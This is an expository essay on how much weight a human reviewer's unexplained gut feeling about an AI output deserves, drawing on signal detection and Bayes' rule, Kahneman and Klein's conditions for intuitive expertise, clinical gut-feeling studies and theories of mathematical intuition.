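# Human intuition as a check on AI outputs, and where it stops working

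## What an intuitive check is and how to express what it is worth

An intuitive check, or gut check, is a quick, unexplained judgement to accept, doubt or reject an AI system's output, made before or instead of analysing it. The output may be a proof, a program, a diagnosis or a plain factual answer. The reviewer is the person who judges the output and is responsible for accepting it. Research on such judgements is much older than these AI systems. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, traces it to two earlier works. Adriaan de Groot's 1946 study gave reason to trust intuition, since it found that chess grandmasters saw the most promising moves almost at once. Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about twenty studies gave reason to doubt it, because simple statistical formulas beat human forecasters in almost every case.

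Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove a lemma and gets back a clean two-page proof. She finds no false statements on a first reading, but the middle of the argument bothers her. When a colleague asks what is wrong with it, she can't say.

Others have described unease like hers. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't smell bad math* reports that Tao calls it a "metaphorical mathematical smell", a sense that something is wrong. He was describing AI proofs that looked perfect but contained mistakes no human would have made. People with far less training rely on something similar. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), some students said they spot an AI's fabrications because an answer is "illogical" or "doesn't make sense". The researchers doubted that this works well, since an AI can be convincingly wrong, and students may catch only the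 fabrications that clash with what they already believe.

So the mathematician's unease might be worth a great deal or nothing. It would be a mistake to dismiss it because she can't give a reason for it, or to treat it as a refutation. She needs to know how much it should change her estimate of the probability that the proof is wrong.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who studied problem-solving in people and in computer programs, gave the account of intuition that Kahneman and Klein both endorse. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. On this account, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

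The account explains why a reviewer can be right without being able to give reasons. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who detected life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. By going through particular incidents with them, researchers identified a range of cues the nurses had been using. Some were missing from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

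But recognition can bring the wrong answer to mind. It gives good answers only where the field offers reliable cues and the person has had a chance to learn them, and an answer may come to mind even when neither is true. Psychologists call fast judgement System 1 and slow judgement System 2. System 1 is automatic, involuntary and nearly effortless. System 2 is deliberate and takes attention, as when someone works out 17 × 24 or checks a proof line by line. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of checking would show that it costs 5, yet about half the students at the most selective American universities answered 10 cents, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

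The wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle doesn't feel like a guess. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell from the experience alone whether an intuition comes from skill or from a crude shortcut. So our mathematician can't find out which one produced her unease by examining it more closely.

### A feeling about the proof, and confidence in the verdict

A mathematician who says "This looks wrong" is judging the proof, whereas one who says "I'm sure it's wrong" is judging herself, or at least how reliable her judgement is today. People often confuse these two judgements, which matters here because one can be right when the other is wrong.

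Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out the standard distinction between type 1 and type 2 judgements. A type 1 judgement is about the state of the world, such as whether an error is present. A type 2 judgement is a person's confidence in a type 1 answer, and researchers score it by how well it separates that person's correct answers from the incorrect ones. A shy person might rate every answer "low confidence" and still be right most of the time. But if someone's type 1 answers are at chance, the correct ones are lucky guesses, and introspection can't identify them. A reviewer whose alarms carry no information therefore can't do better by acting only on the alarms she feels sure of.

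Kahneman and Klein make a similar distinction for experts. Experts can be very good at noticing anomalies, which are broken patterns in the situation they are observing. But telling their own sound intuitions from faulty ones would require detecting patterns in their own minds, and even experts do not seem to have that skill. A reviewer should therefore record the alarm and the confidence separately, and rely on the alarm rather than the confidence.

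Deciding to reject the output is a further step. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and then deciding whether to override the system. A reviewer can take an alarm seriously and still accept the output, for instance after a second reading.

### Four numbers

What an alarm is worth depends on how the reviewer responds to both wrong and correct outputs. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs she flags. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs she flags.

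The hit rate is often quoted, but it means very little alone because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, rejecting everything would detect every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people work with AI, likewise says that counting only hits "rewards suspicion" and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are AI models, adds a separate count of the hits in which the overseer names the criterion that the output actually violated. Intuitive checks can't be scored this way, since the reviewer by definition doesn't know what prompted the reaction, so the false-alarm rate is the main protection against mistaking a suspicious temperament for skill.

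The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reaction is when the output is wrong than when it is right. For an alarm, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or *H*/*F*. *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. Despite the high hit rate, the likelihood ratio is only 1.7, so an alarm from such an overseer should hardly change anyone's mind.

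The last of the four is the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone has looked. It enters through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance of error is odds of 1 to 4. Medical texts such as *Bayes at the Bedside* and *Diagnostic tests performance indices* use the rule to interpret test results, and it carries over directly to a reviewer's reaction:

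$$\text{odds of error after the reaction} = \text{odds of error before it} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

### The same reviewer at two base rates

A hypothetical reviewer flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, so her flags have a likelihood ratio of 6. She reviews 1,000 outputs from a system that is wrong 30% of the time, then 1,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time.

| | 30% wrong | 1% wrong |
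|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs she flags | 180 | 6 |
| Correct outputs she flags | 70 | 99 |
| Share of her alarms that are true | 72% | 5.7% |
| Wrong outputs among those she passes | 120 of 750 (16%) | 4 of 895 (0.4%) |

With the first system, odds of 3 to 7 become 18 to 7, and an alarm means the output is probably wrong. With the second, odds of 1 to 99 become 6 to 99. Nothing about the reviewer has changed, yet 99 of her 105 alarms are false. (The example holds her two rates fixed. Real people tend to grow less watchful when a machine is in charge, so her hit rate with the second system might well be lower.)

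Results in general practice can look much like the second column. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reported on 3,890 children with acute illnesses in Flanders. The doctors recorded whether they felt something was wrong with each child, "even if the clinician was unsure why". Of these children, 21 were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about 13 of the 21, and also about 107 of the other children. The likelihood ratio was 22.4, far better than the invented reviewer's, but only 10.8% of the alarms were true.

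The alarms can still be useful. By looking again at 120 children, about 3% of the total, the doctors could have re-examined more than half of the serious cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much effort a second look takes and how much harm a miss does, and for sick children it plainly is. The ratio may make the doctors look more accurate than they were, though, because they referred the children they were uneasy about more often, and the extra tests may have turned up infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

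### What it means when no alarm comes

Silence has a likelihood ratio of its own. It is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer passes divided by the share of correct outputs that she passes:

$$\text{LR}_{\text{alarm}} = \frac{H}{F} \qquad\qquad \text{LR}_{\text{no alarm}} = \frac{1-H}{1-F}$$

For the invented reviewer, the second ratio is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Her silence is much weaker evidence than her alarm, because it cuts the odds of error by a little more than half, while her alarm multiplies them by six. With the system that is wrong 30% of the time, about one in six of the outputs that don't bother her are wrong.

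From another reviewer it could be the other way round. Signal detection theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies to checking, separates a person's ability to tell wrong from right from the readiness to raise an alarm. It measures the ability by

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The invented reviewer has a *d′* of about 1.5. Suppose her ability stays put and she becomes reluctant to speak up, so that her hit rate falls to 30%. Her false-alarm rate then falls to about 2%, an alarm from her has a likelihood ratio of 15, and her silence, at 0.7, says next to nothing. If instead she flags at the slightest doubt and catches 90% of errors, she also flags about 40% of correct outputs. Now the alarm is worth only 2.25, but her silence, at 0.17, is quite informative. So the likelihood ratio isn't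 a fixed trait of a person, and asking a reviewer to "be more careful" changes what both of her reactions mean.

Feeling no alarm is also different from feeling that all is well. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, asked doctors about the two separately. They studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom (28%) turned out to have a serious bacterial infection, a base rate close to that of the first column above. Doctors felt alarm about 42 children, 23 of whom had a serious infection, which gives alarm a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Of the 120 children who prompted no alarm, 23 (19%) had a serious infection, but of the 46 about whom doctors felt reassured, only two (4%) did. Reassurance was 8.8 times as common when there was no serious infection as when there was one. That estimate is imprecise,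 with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 34.8, but the gap between 19% and 4% suggests that reviewers should be able to answer that an output looks wrong, that it looks right, or that they have no feeling either way.

The likelihood ratio has to measure what the feeling adds to the evidence already in the odds. If the mathematician has already marked the proof down for its odd notation, and that notation is what makes her uneasy, multiplying by the full ratio counts the same evidence twice. Medical studies disagree about how much the feeling adds. Among the 3,369 children whose illness had seemed mild on ordinary clinical assessment, Van den Bruel and colleagues found that the feeling still had a likelihood ratio of 25.5, although only six of those children were seriously ill. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, a larger English study of 8,394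 children with coughs and respiratory infections, found no association between gut feeling and the child's return to the doctor after adjusting for other factors. That result is hard to interpret because the uneasy doctors also prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children, which may have prevented some of the returns. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a feeling adds much once the reviewer has written down everything she can see.

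Before a reviewer measures her own hit and false-alarm rates, she has to ask whether her field could have taught anyone reliable intuitions, and then how intuition fails there, including on outputs selected to seem right. Once she has measured her rates, she can use them to decide in advance what to do when an output seems wrong to her.

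## Deciding whether a field can train reliable intuition

Experience makes some people's first impressions trustworthy but makes other people only more confident. Two groups of psychologists have approached this difference in opposite ways. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study how experienced people make good decisions where they work, such as at fires and in hospital wards. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition look for mistakes by comparing people's judgements with a formula or a rule of logic, often in a laboratory. Gary Klein, known for his work in naturalistic decision making, and Daniel Kahneman, known for his in heuristics and biases, spent several years trying to identify where they disagreed. In their 2009 paper, they ended up agreeing on how to tell which fields can train intuition.

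### Fire commanders who considered one option

In 1985 Klein's team set out to learn how fire commanders choose what to do when they have only seconds. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports their interviews with 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back through it looking for decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 in 32 incidents. The team had expected to hear about decisions the officers found hard, but heard about very few. At 127 of the decision points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. Officers compared two or more options less than 12% of the time, and they generally didn't feel they were making decisions at all.

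Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, the commander takes the first plausible option that comes to mind and imagines carrying it out. If something would go wrong, the commander adjusts the plan and moves on to another option only if no adjustment works.

One of the incidents resembles a reviewer's feeling that an output is wrong. An officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the heart of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and he noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed a mismatch, because heat, noise and the effect of water went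 together in the fires he knew.

The study is weak evidence that such judgements are accurate. The researchers studied how the officers decided and did not assess whether they decided correctly, though they came across some errors of judgement. The officers were also relying on memory, in four cases of incidents more than five years old, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. The interviews are better evidence about when recognition is not enough. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took about a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. Its commanders compared options or invented new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in all the other incidents.

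Tasks with answers that researchers can score provide better evidence of accuracy. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases. Some saw a photograph, some read a list of every feature visible in it, and some read the list before seeing the photograph. Residents, who were the least experienced, did better if they read the list before looking, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list. These more experienced doctors seem to have learned which features to look at and which to ignore, and a complete list interfered with that. The neonatal nurses who sensed infections before blood tests detected them used cues that researchers later confirmed with nurses at another hospital and made the basis of a training programme.

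### Clinicians who did worse than formulas

Kahneman began to doubt intuition after his own failed. In the 1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate. He later named this the illusion of validity.

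In Meehl's 1954 review, formulas beat clinicians almost every time. Meehl blamed systematic errors such as ignoring base rates. Clinicians are also inconsistent, and when bored or tired may judge the same case differently on different days. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg found a way to measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy.

Twenty-nine clinical psychologists each rated how psychotic 861 patients were, using only the patients' scores on the eleven scales of a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Clinicians believed that the difference lay in complicated patterns across the scales, so the task should have favoured human judgement over simple arithmetic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. These formulas contained no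 information about the true diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists whose ratings they were based on.

| | Correlation with the true diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula imitating the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula (three scales added, two subtracted) | 0.44 |
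| Best-fitting weighted sum of all eleven scales | 0.46 |

(A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

Goldberg explained the result with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy, *r*, into parts:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

*R*ₑ is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth, so it describes the task, not the judge. *G* is how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best one. *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings, which is roughly a measure of consistency. *C* measures what the judge gains from patterns that no weighted sum can represent. Replacing psychologists with formulas that imitate them makes *R*ₛ equal to 1 and removes the term containing *C*, leaving *G* × *R*ₑ. The formula is therefore more accurate than the psychologist whenever the psychologist loses more through inconsistency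 than they gain from those patterns.

The typical psychologist had a *G* of 0.68, an *R*ₛ of 0.77 and a *C* of only 0.08, on a task with an *R*ₑ of 0.46. Years of practice had not taught the psychologists how much weight to give each cue, and this hurt their accuracy more than inconsistency did. Becoming perfectly consistent would have raised the typical psychologist's accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.31. By the same equation, learning the right weights while staying just as inconsistent would have raised it to about 0.40. Kahneman and Klein nonetheless treat the study as a dramatic illustration of the harm that inconsistency does.

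*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, later combined the results of 136 comparisons between people and formulas, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference, according to Kahneman and Klein. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the human judge. That is true of 128 of the 136 studies, but just over half of those were ties. The meta-analysis included only predictions about people. It therefore left out weather forecasters and people who bet on horses, whom Larrick and Feiler name among the best human judges studied.

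### Which experts, and compared with what

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two traditions reached conflicting conclusions because they mostly studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at experts on behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had looked mainly at experts in static subjects, such as physics. He drew up two lists from the evidence. The first contained experts who had performed well: livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. The second contained those who had performed poorly despite their experience: stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians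 and auditors were on both lists.

The traditions also measured expertise differently. In naturalistic studies, an expert is usually someone colleagues regard as one of the best, whereas Meehl and Goldberg compared people with the best available use of the same information. A clinician can easily do better than a beginner and still do worse than a formula. This matters when choosing someone to review AI outputs, because the person a team considers best at spotting bad ones may still raise alarms that carry little information.

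### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein base their joint conclusion on Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. If that is right, an intuition can be skilled only when the situation contains cues reliably associated with the outcome and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

A high-validity environment is a setting with reliable cues. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, even if nobody has yet put the sign into words. Public information doesn't reliably show that a share is about to rise, because if it did, buyers would already have pushed up the price. A high-validity environment can still involve uncertainty. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but some bets are better than others, and players can learn to recognise them.

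In Goldberg's equation, *R*ₑ represents the validity of the cues, to the extent that a weighted sum can capture it. Larrick and Feiler treat a task's predictability as an upper limit on any judge's long-run performance. For example, watching thousands of fair coin flips can't make anyone an expert at predicting them.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a field has valid cues. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic forecasts by highly educated specialists over about fifteen years. Kahneman and Klein report that the specialists' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that such forecasting is impossible. Their argument risks being circular, because they infer a lack of valid cues from the experts' failure and then use that lack to explain the failure. They also offer a separate reason, which is that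 Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could have been female, and the twentieth century would then have been very different in ways nobody could have foreseen.

If a formula predicts outcomes better than experts do from the same information, the field has valid cues that the experts haven't learned to use properly, as happened with the questionnaire. The same test would work for AI outputs. If some measurable feature, such as the number of sources in an answer, predicts which outputs are wrong, reviewers have at least something to learn. Failing to find such a feature is weaker evidence that there is nothing to learn, because useful cues may be unrecorded, as they were for the neonatal nurses.

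The opportunity to learn depends on practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler point out that the 10,000 hours researchers often cite for expertise comes from counting the hours of people who succeeded, and some chess players have become grandmasters in about 3,000. More hours stop helping if the cases never get harder. People can also learn cues from others. Medical students, for example, learn from thousands of past studies before they see patients, and then practise with a senior doctor who corrects them.

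But a profession can also pass on its mistakes. Baseball scouts had plenty of players to watch and results to learn from, yet, as Kahneman and Klein acknowledge, they gave too much weight to things like a player's appearance. Larrick and Feiler add that teams overvalued speed until statistical analysis corrected them. So valid cues and ample experience are necessary for reliable intuition but don't guarantee it, perhaps because a field's members can look at the wrong cues and have no reason to try others. Kahneman and Klein also set no minimum for how valid the cues must be, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies the test.

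Later reviews have mostly refined the conditions. Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) again uses task characteristics to explain why some professions show more skill than others.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

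Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied how people learn from experience, introduced the term "wicked environment" for settings in which feedback misleads. His best example, which Kahneman and Klein repeat, is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then moved on to the next patient without washing his hands. The patients he had picked out did fall ill, because he was infecting them.

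His conditions for learning were in some ways excellent, because he saw many cases and got clear answers fairly quickly. But the outcomes depended on his own judgement. The extra referrals and tests that followed the Flemish doctors' unease may have caused a milder form of the same problem.

Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly, for feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. The difference matters in practice because a reviewer who never learns how an output turned out has an untrained intuition, while one who gets misleading feedback develops a wrong intuition and is probably more confident in it.

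Feedback often misleads because the judge sees only part of it. Managers find out how well the people they hired perform, but not how well the people they rejected would have performed. They therefore can't compare candidates who have the qualities they look for with candidates who don't, so they can't tell whether those qualities predict success. Shop managers have a subtler version of this problem. They can count leftover stock to see how much they over-ordered, but when everything sells, they know only that they ordered too little, not by how much. Over time they come to underestimate demand, even with training and a financial incentive to get it right.

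### Can confidence ever be informative?

Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is a poor guide to skill because it depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and much less on how good that information is. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very confident. An AI answer that gives the same poor reason in three forms might well have this effect on a reviewer.

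People who say they are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time, but Larrick and Feiler cite a study of meteorologists in which it rained 90% of the times they had put the chance of rain at 90%. Experienced bridge players were almost as accurate. Both groups repeatedly state their confidence as a number or bet on it, then find out what happened. So the conditions that make an intuition trustworthy can make confidence informative too, if the person gets feedback on that confidence. Without a history of such feedback, a reviewer's statement that she is sure adds very little.

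### Skill at one task and not the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some parts of their jobs and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is typical of professionals. An auditor may be skilled with "hard" data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced.

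Professionals and the people watching them both find it hard to see where reliable intuition ends. Analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but little on long-term ones, so the confidence they have earned in short-term judgements spreads to long-term ones. Kahneman thought this partly explained the illusion of validity. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to it, perhaps because they face direct consequences when they are wrong. Structural engineers, for example, tend to refuse questions about materials they don't work with.

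Klein was more interested in what happens when an expert doing a familiar job meets an unfamiliar case. Good experts often notice that the case is unusual. Some physicians realise that a patient's symptoms fit no disease they know, and start searching deliberately for the right diagnosis. The officer in the hot, quiet house likewise sensed that the fire wasn't behaving like other fires. These experts noticed that a situation didn't fit the patterns they knew, whereas Kahneman would have had to notice a fault in his own judgement of the officer candidates, which even experts don't seem able to do.

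*A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) suggests that a skill can fail to transfer even to a very similar task. In the experiment, experts attempted a task with the same logical structure as one they were skilled at, but in a different context. Their performance fell sharply without the familiar cues. Green and colleagues conclude that the experts had relied more on rules of thumb tied to the context than on an understanding of the problem. Similarly, chess masters can remember a position after a brief look far better than beginners can if it could have come from a real game, but Larrick and Feiler note that they have no advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

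A programmer who has reviewed other people's code for twenty years may have less experience relevant to AI-written code than it seems. In people's code, clumsy writing and careless mistakes may go together, which makes clumsiness a useful cue. If an AI system writes equally tidy code whether or not it is correct, the programmer loses that cue and may not notice.

### Questions to ask about a reviewing job

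A reviewer of AI output has to judge whether the system got something wrong, which can be much harder than judging the subject itself. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar situation in sports betting. Experts on American football can predict the winning margin quite accurately over many games, but they can't predict which teams will do better than the published prediction, because it already reflects what the experts know. Similarly, a doctor may be very good at diagnosis and still have no idea which of a good system's diagnoses are wrong. She can add something if she knows facts the system lacks, or if its mistakes show signs she can learn to recognise.

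If such cues might exist, the most important remaining question is whether the reviewer learns the true answer, for the outputs she rejected as well as those she accepted. She also needs to learn it while she still remembers what she noticed, or else write down her reaction at the time. The number of errors among her cases limits what she can learn. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a thousand outputs contain only about ten errors. Few borrowers default, and for this reason Kahneman and Klein consider spotting bad loans a low-validity task and recommend leaving it to algorithms. Finally, the cases should come from the same model, because a new version may make different mistakes, which would put some of her learning out of date.

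In one hypothetical job, an analyst at an electricity company reviews an AI system's forecasts of the next day's demand in 20 districts. About 5% of the forecasts are badly wrong. In another hypothetical job, an AI system recommends 60 job applicants a year to a manager, who hires the 12 whose recommendations feel right to her.

| | Electricity forecasts | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer learn the true answer? | Yes, for every forecast | Only for the people she hires |
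| How soon? | The next day | After a year or so |
| On how many cases? | 7,300 a year, about 365 of them badly wrong | 12 a year |
| From the same model? | Yes, for two years | No, the supplier updates it every few months |

The analyst's position is much like a weather forecaster's. Her intuition has a use because the true figure arrives too late for today's decision, but it arrives early enough for her to learn from it. She also sees the figure regardless of what she thought of the forecast. She might learn that the system does badly on days when a large factory closes. Her skill could still be small, because a good forecasting system may already use most of the information she has. If so, a few months of her recorded reactions would show it.

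The manager could go on for decades without finding out whether her intuition is reliable. Suppose 10 of her 12 recruits do well. She will probably think she is a good judge of the system's recommendations, but if 50 of the 60 applicants would have done well, choosing at random would on average have given the same result. She may also help and encourage her recruits because she believes in them, in which case her judgement would partly cause the success that seems to confirm it.

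More years in the job won't make a hiring manager's intuition reliable, but better feedback might. She could write down how she felt about each AI recommendation before making a decision, then hire a few randomly chosen applicants who didn't feel right. Few managers would agree to that. Getting this feedback is far easier when the outputs are programs or summaries, because somebody can check a random sample of the rejected ones.

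## Where mathematical intuition comes from and how practice extends it

Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of experts who perform well, and they can learn from good feedback, since a proof or a counterexample may eventually settle whether a hunch was right. But it is hard to say what cues they could be recognising, because they cannot perceive an infinite set the way a firefighter perceives heat and noise. If intuition is recognition, a mathematician who feels that a proof is wrong must be recognising something, and the errors she notices will depend on what she recognises.

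Mathematical intuition may come from treating abstract objects as physical ones. Mathematicians may also develop new intuitions through years of proving things and being corrected. Both explanations could be true, but they imply different blind spots.

### From small piles to infinity

The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive psychologist Rafael Núñez give a detailed version of the first answer in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They start with subitizing, the ability to see how many objects there are without counting them. Infants already have this ability, and it works for up to about four objects. The mathematician Bonnie Gold points out in her review for the Mathematical Association of America that it doesn't go far, since people can subitize 4 but not 4 + 3.

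To go further, people use what Lakoff and Núñez call conceptual metaphors, which let them understand an abstract idea through the structure of a bodily or spatial one. *On Conceptual Metaphors In Mathematics* (Pogonowski, 2017) quotes their definition of a conceptual metaphor as an "inference-preserving" mapping, which means that conclusions about the physical thing carry over to the abstract one. When a child pushes two piles of stones together, it makes no difference which pile she moves. If she thinks of numbers as piles, it will seem obvious to her that 3 + 2 = 2 + 3.

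Lakoff and Núñez trace arithmetic to metaphors based on four activities: collecting objects, building objects out of parts, measuring with a stick and moving along a path. Each makes different ideas easy to grasp. Zero is awkward for someone collecting stones, because an empty pile is hardly a pile. For someone walking along a path, zero is the starting point, and the negative numbers lie in the other direction. Other metaphors link one part of mathematics to another, as when people treat numbers as points on a line.

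People only ever collect finitely many stones, so these activities can't supply the idea of a completed infinity. Lakoff and Núñez propose that this idea comes from the "basic metaphor of infinity", in which people think of an endless process as if it had an end and a final result. For example, someone can start with an empty set and add 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Each stage gives a finite set, and there is always another stage. The metaphor adds a last stage, at which the set contains every natural number. They think the same step gives people the ideas of infinite sums, limits and the point "at infinity" where parallel lines meet. In each case, people also assume that there is exactly one final result.

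### A limit as a walk that arrives

Suppose someone walks towards a wall one metre away and covers half the remaining distance with each step. She has covered 1/2 of the metre, then 3/4, then 7/8. Her walk never ends, but if it had a final result, she would be at the wall. The limit of this sequence is 1, so the metaphor of motion gives the right answer. Mathematicians also use this metaphor when they say that a sequence "approaches" or "tends to" its limit. Lakoff and Núñez argue that people actually think of limits as motion, and that the standard definition doesn't capture this.

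By that definition, a sequence *x*ₙ has the limit *L* if

$$\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is an } N \text{ such that } |x_n - L| < \varepsilon \text{ for all } n > N$$

For any distance, however small, there is a step from which the walker stays within that distance of the wall. For a millimetre, this is the tenth step. The definition doesn't involve movement or arrival.

This difference affects whether a number is a sequence's limit. With every step, the walker also gets closer to a point two metres away, but 2 isn't her limit because she never comes within a metre of it. A sequence can have a limit without getting closer to it at every step. The sequence 1, 1/4, 1/3, 1/16, 1/5, 1/36, … has the limit 0, although every second step takes it further from 0. The sequence 1, 1, 1, … has the limit 1, although its terms never change.

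The metaphor is more treacherous when someone assumes that whatever is true at every stage is also true of the limit. Draw a row of *n* equal semicircles along a straight line one metre long. Each semicircle has a length of π/2*n*, so together they measure π/2, or about 1.57 metres, however many there are. As *n* increases, the bumps get flatter and the curve, *C*ₙ, closes in on the straight line. Every stage of the process has a length of 1.57 metres, so it is tempting to think that the final result does too. But the line is one metre long:

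$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \text{length}(C_n) = \frac{\pi}{2} \qquad \text{but} \qquad \text{length}\left(\lim_{n\to\infty} C_n\right) = 1$$

Lakoff and Núñez call this example the "length paradox". The reviewer for American Scientist (2001) replied that there is no paradox, because length is not continuous in the relevant sense. Two curves can be as close together as you like and still differ in length. A proof that assumes without justification that the limit of the lengths equals the length of the limit is therefore wrong at that step, but a reader who pictures the curve settling onto the line might well sense nothing wrong.

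### What the critics found

The mathematical errors in the book drew the most criticism. Lakoff and Núñez try to construct infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They begin with sets of numbers between 0 and 1/*n* that satisfy nine standard axioms. Gold pointed out in an MAA review that no such sets exist, because the axioms require each set to contain 0 and 1. Gold also objected to their "first infinitesimal number", which can't exist because half of any infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal. The American Scientist reviewer found that their proof of Euler's formula was circular, because it used *e* raised to an imaginary power before defining it.

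In their reply to Gold, Lakoff and Núñez apologised for some sloppy passages and blamed other errors on the publisher's editing. But they denied that the "first infinitesimal" was a mistake, because they were describing how people think, not proving theorems. On their account, the metaphor of infinity produces a first infinitesimal whether or not formal mathematics has one. That may be a fair defence of the book as psychology, but it also means the metaphor can lead people to believe in a number that doesn't exist.

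Another of Pogonowski's examples starts with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but reaches only about 14.4 after a million terms. Dividing each term by the sum of all the terms up to that point gives a new series that also grows without limit, but reaches only about 3.5 after a million terms. Repeating this step gives a slower series each time. According to the basic metaphor of infinity, this endless process should have a final result, the slowest-growing series of all. No such series exists, because the same step would produce a slower one. The metaphor leads people to assume that an object exists and is unique, which mathematicians have to prove.

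It is also unclear whether people need these metaphors. Pogonowski accepts that they may help people form elementary notions but doubts that they are the main source of advanced ones. Mathematicians often construct strange objects to find out where their intuitions fail, and he doesn't see how metaphors could lead to these. The American Scientist reviewer suspected that mathematicians work directly with advanced concepts once they have developed them. For the point at infinity, Lakoff and Núñez describe a sequence of longer and longer triangles, but they acknowledge that no experiment shows that people think of it this way. Someone might just as easily picture railway tracks meeting at the horizon, so being able to fit a metaphor to an existing concept is weak evidence that anyone used it to form that concept.

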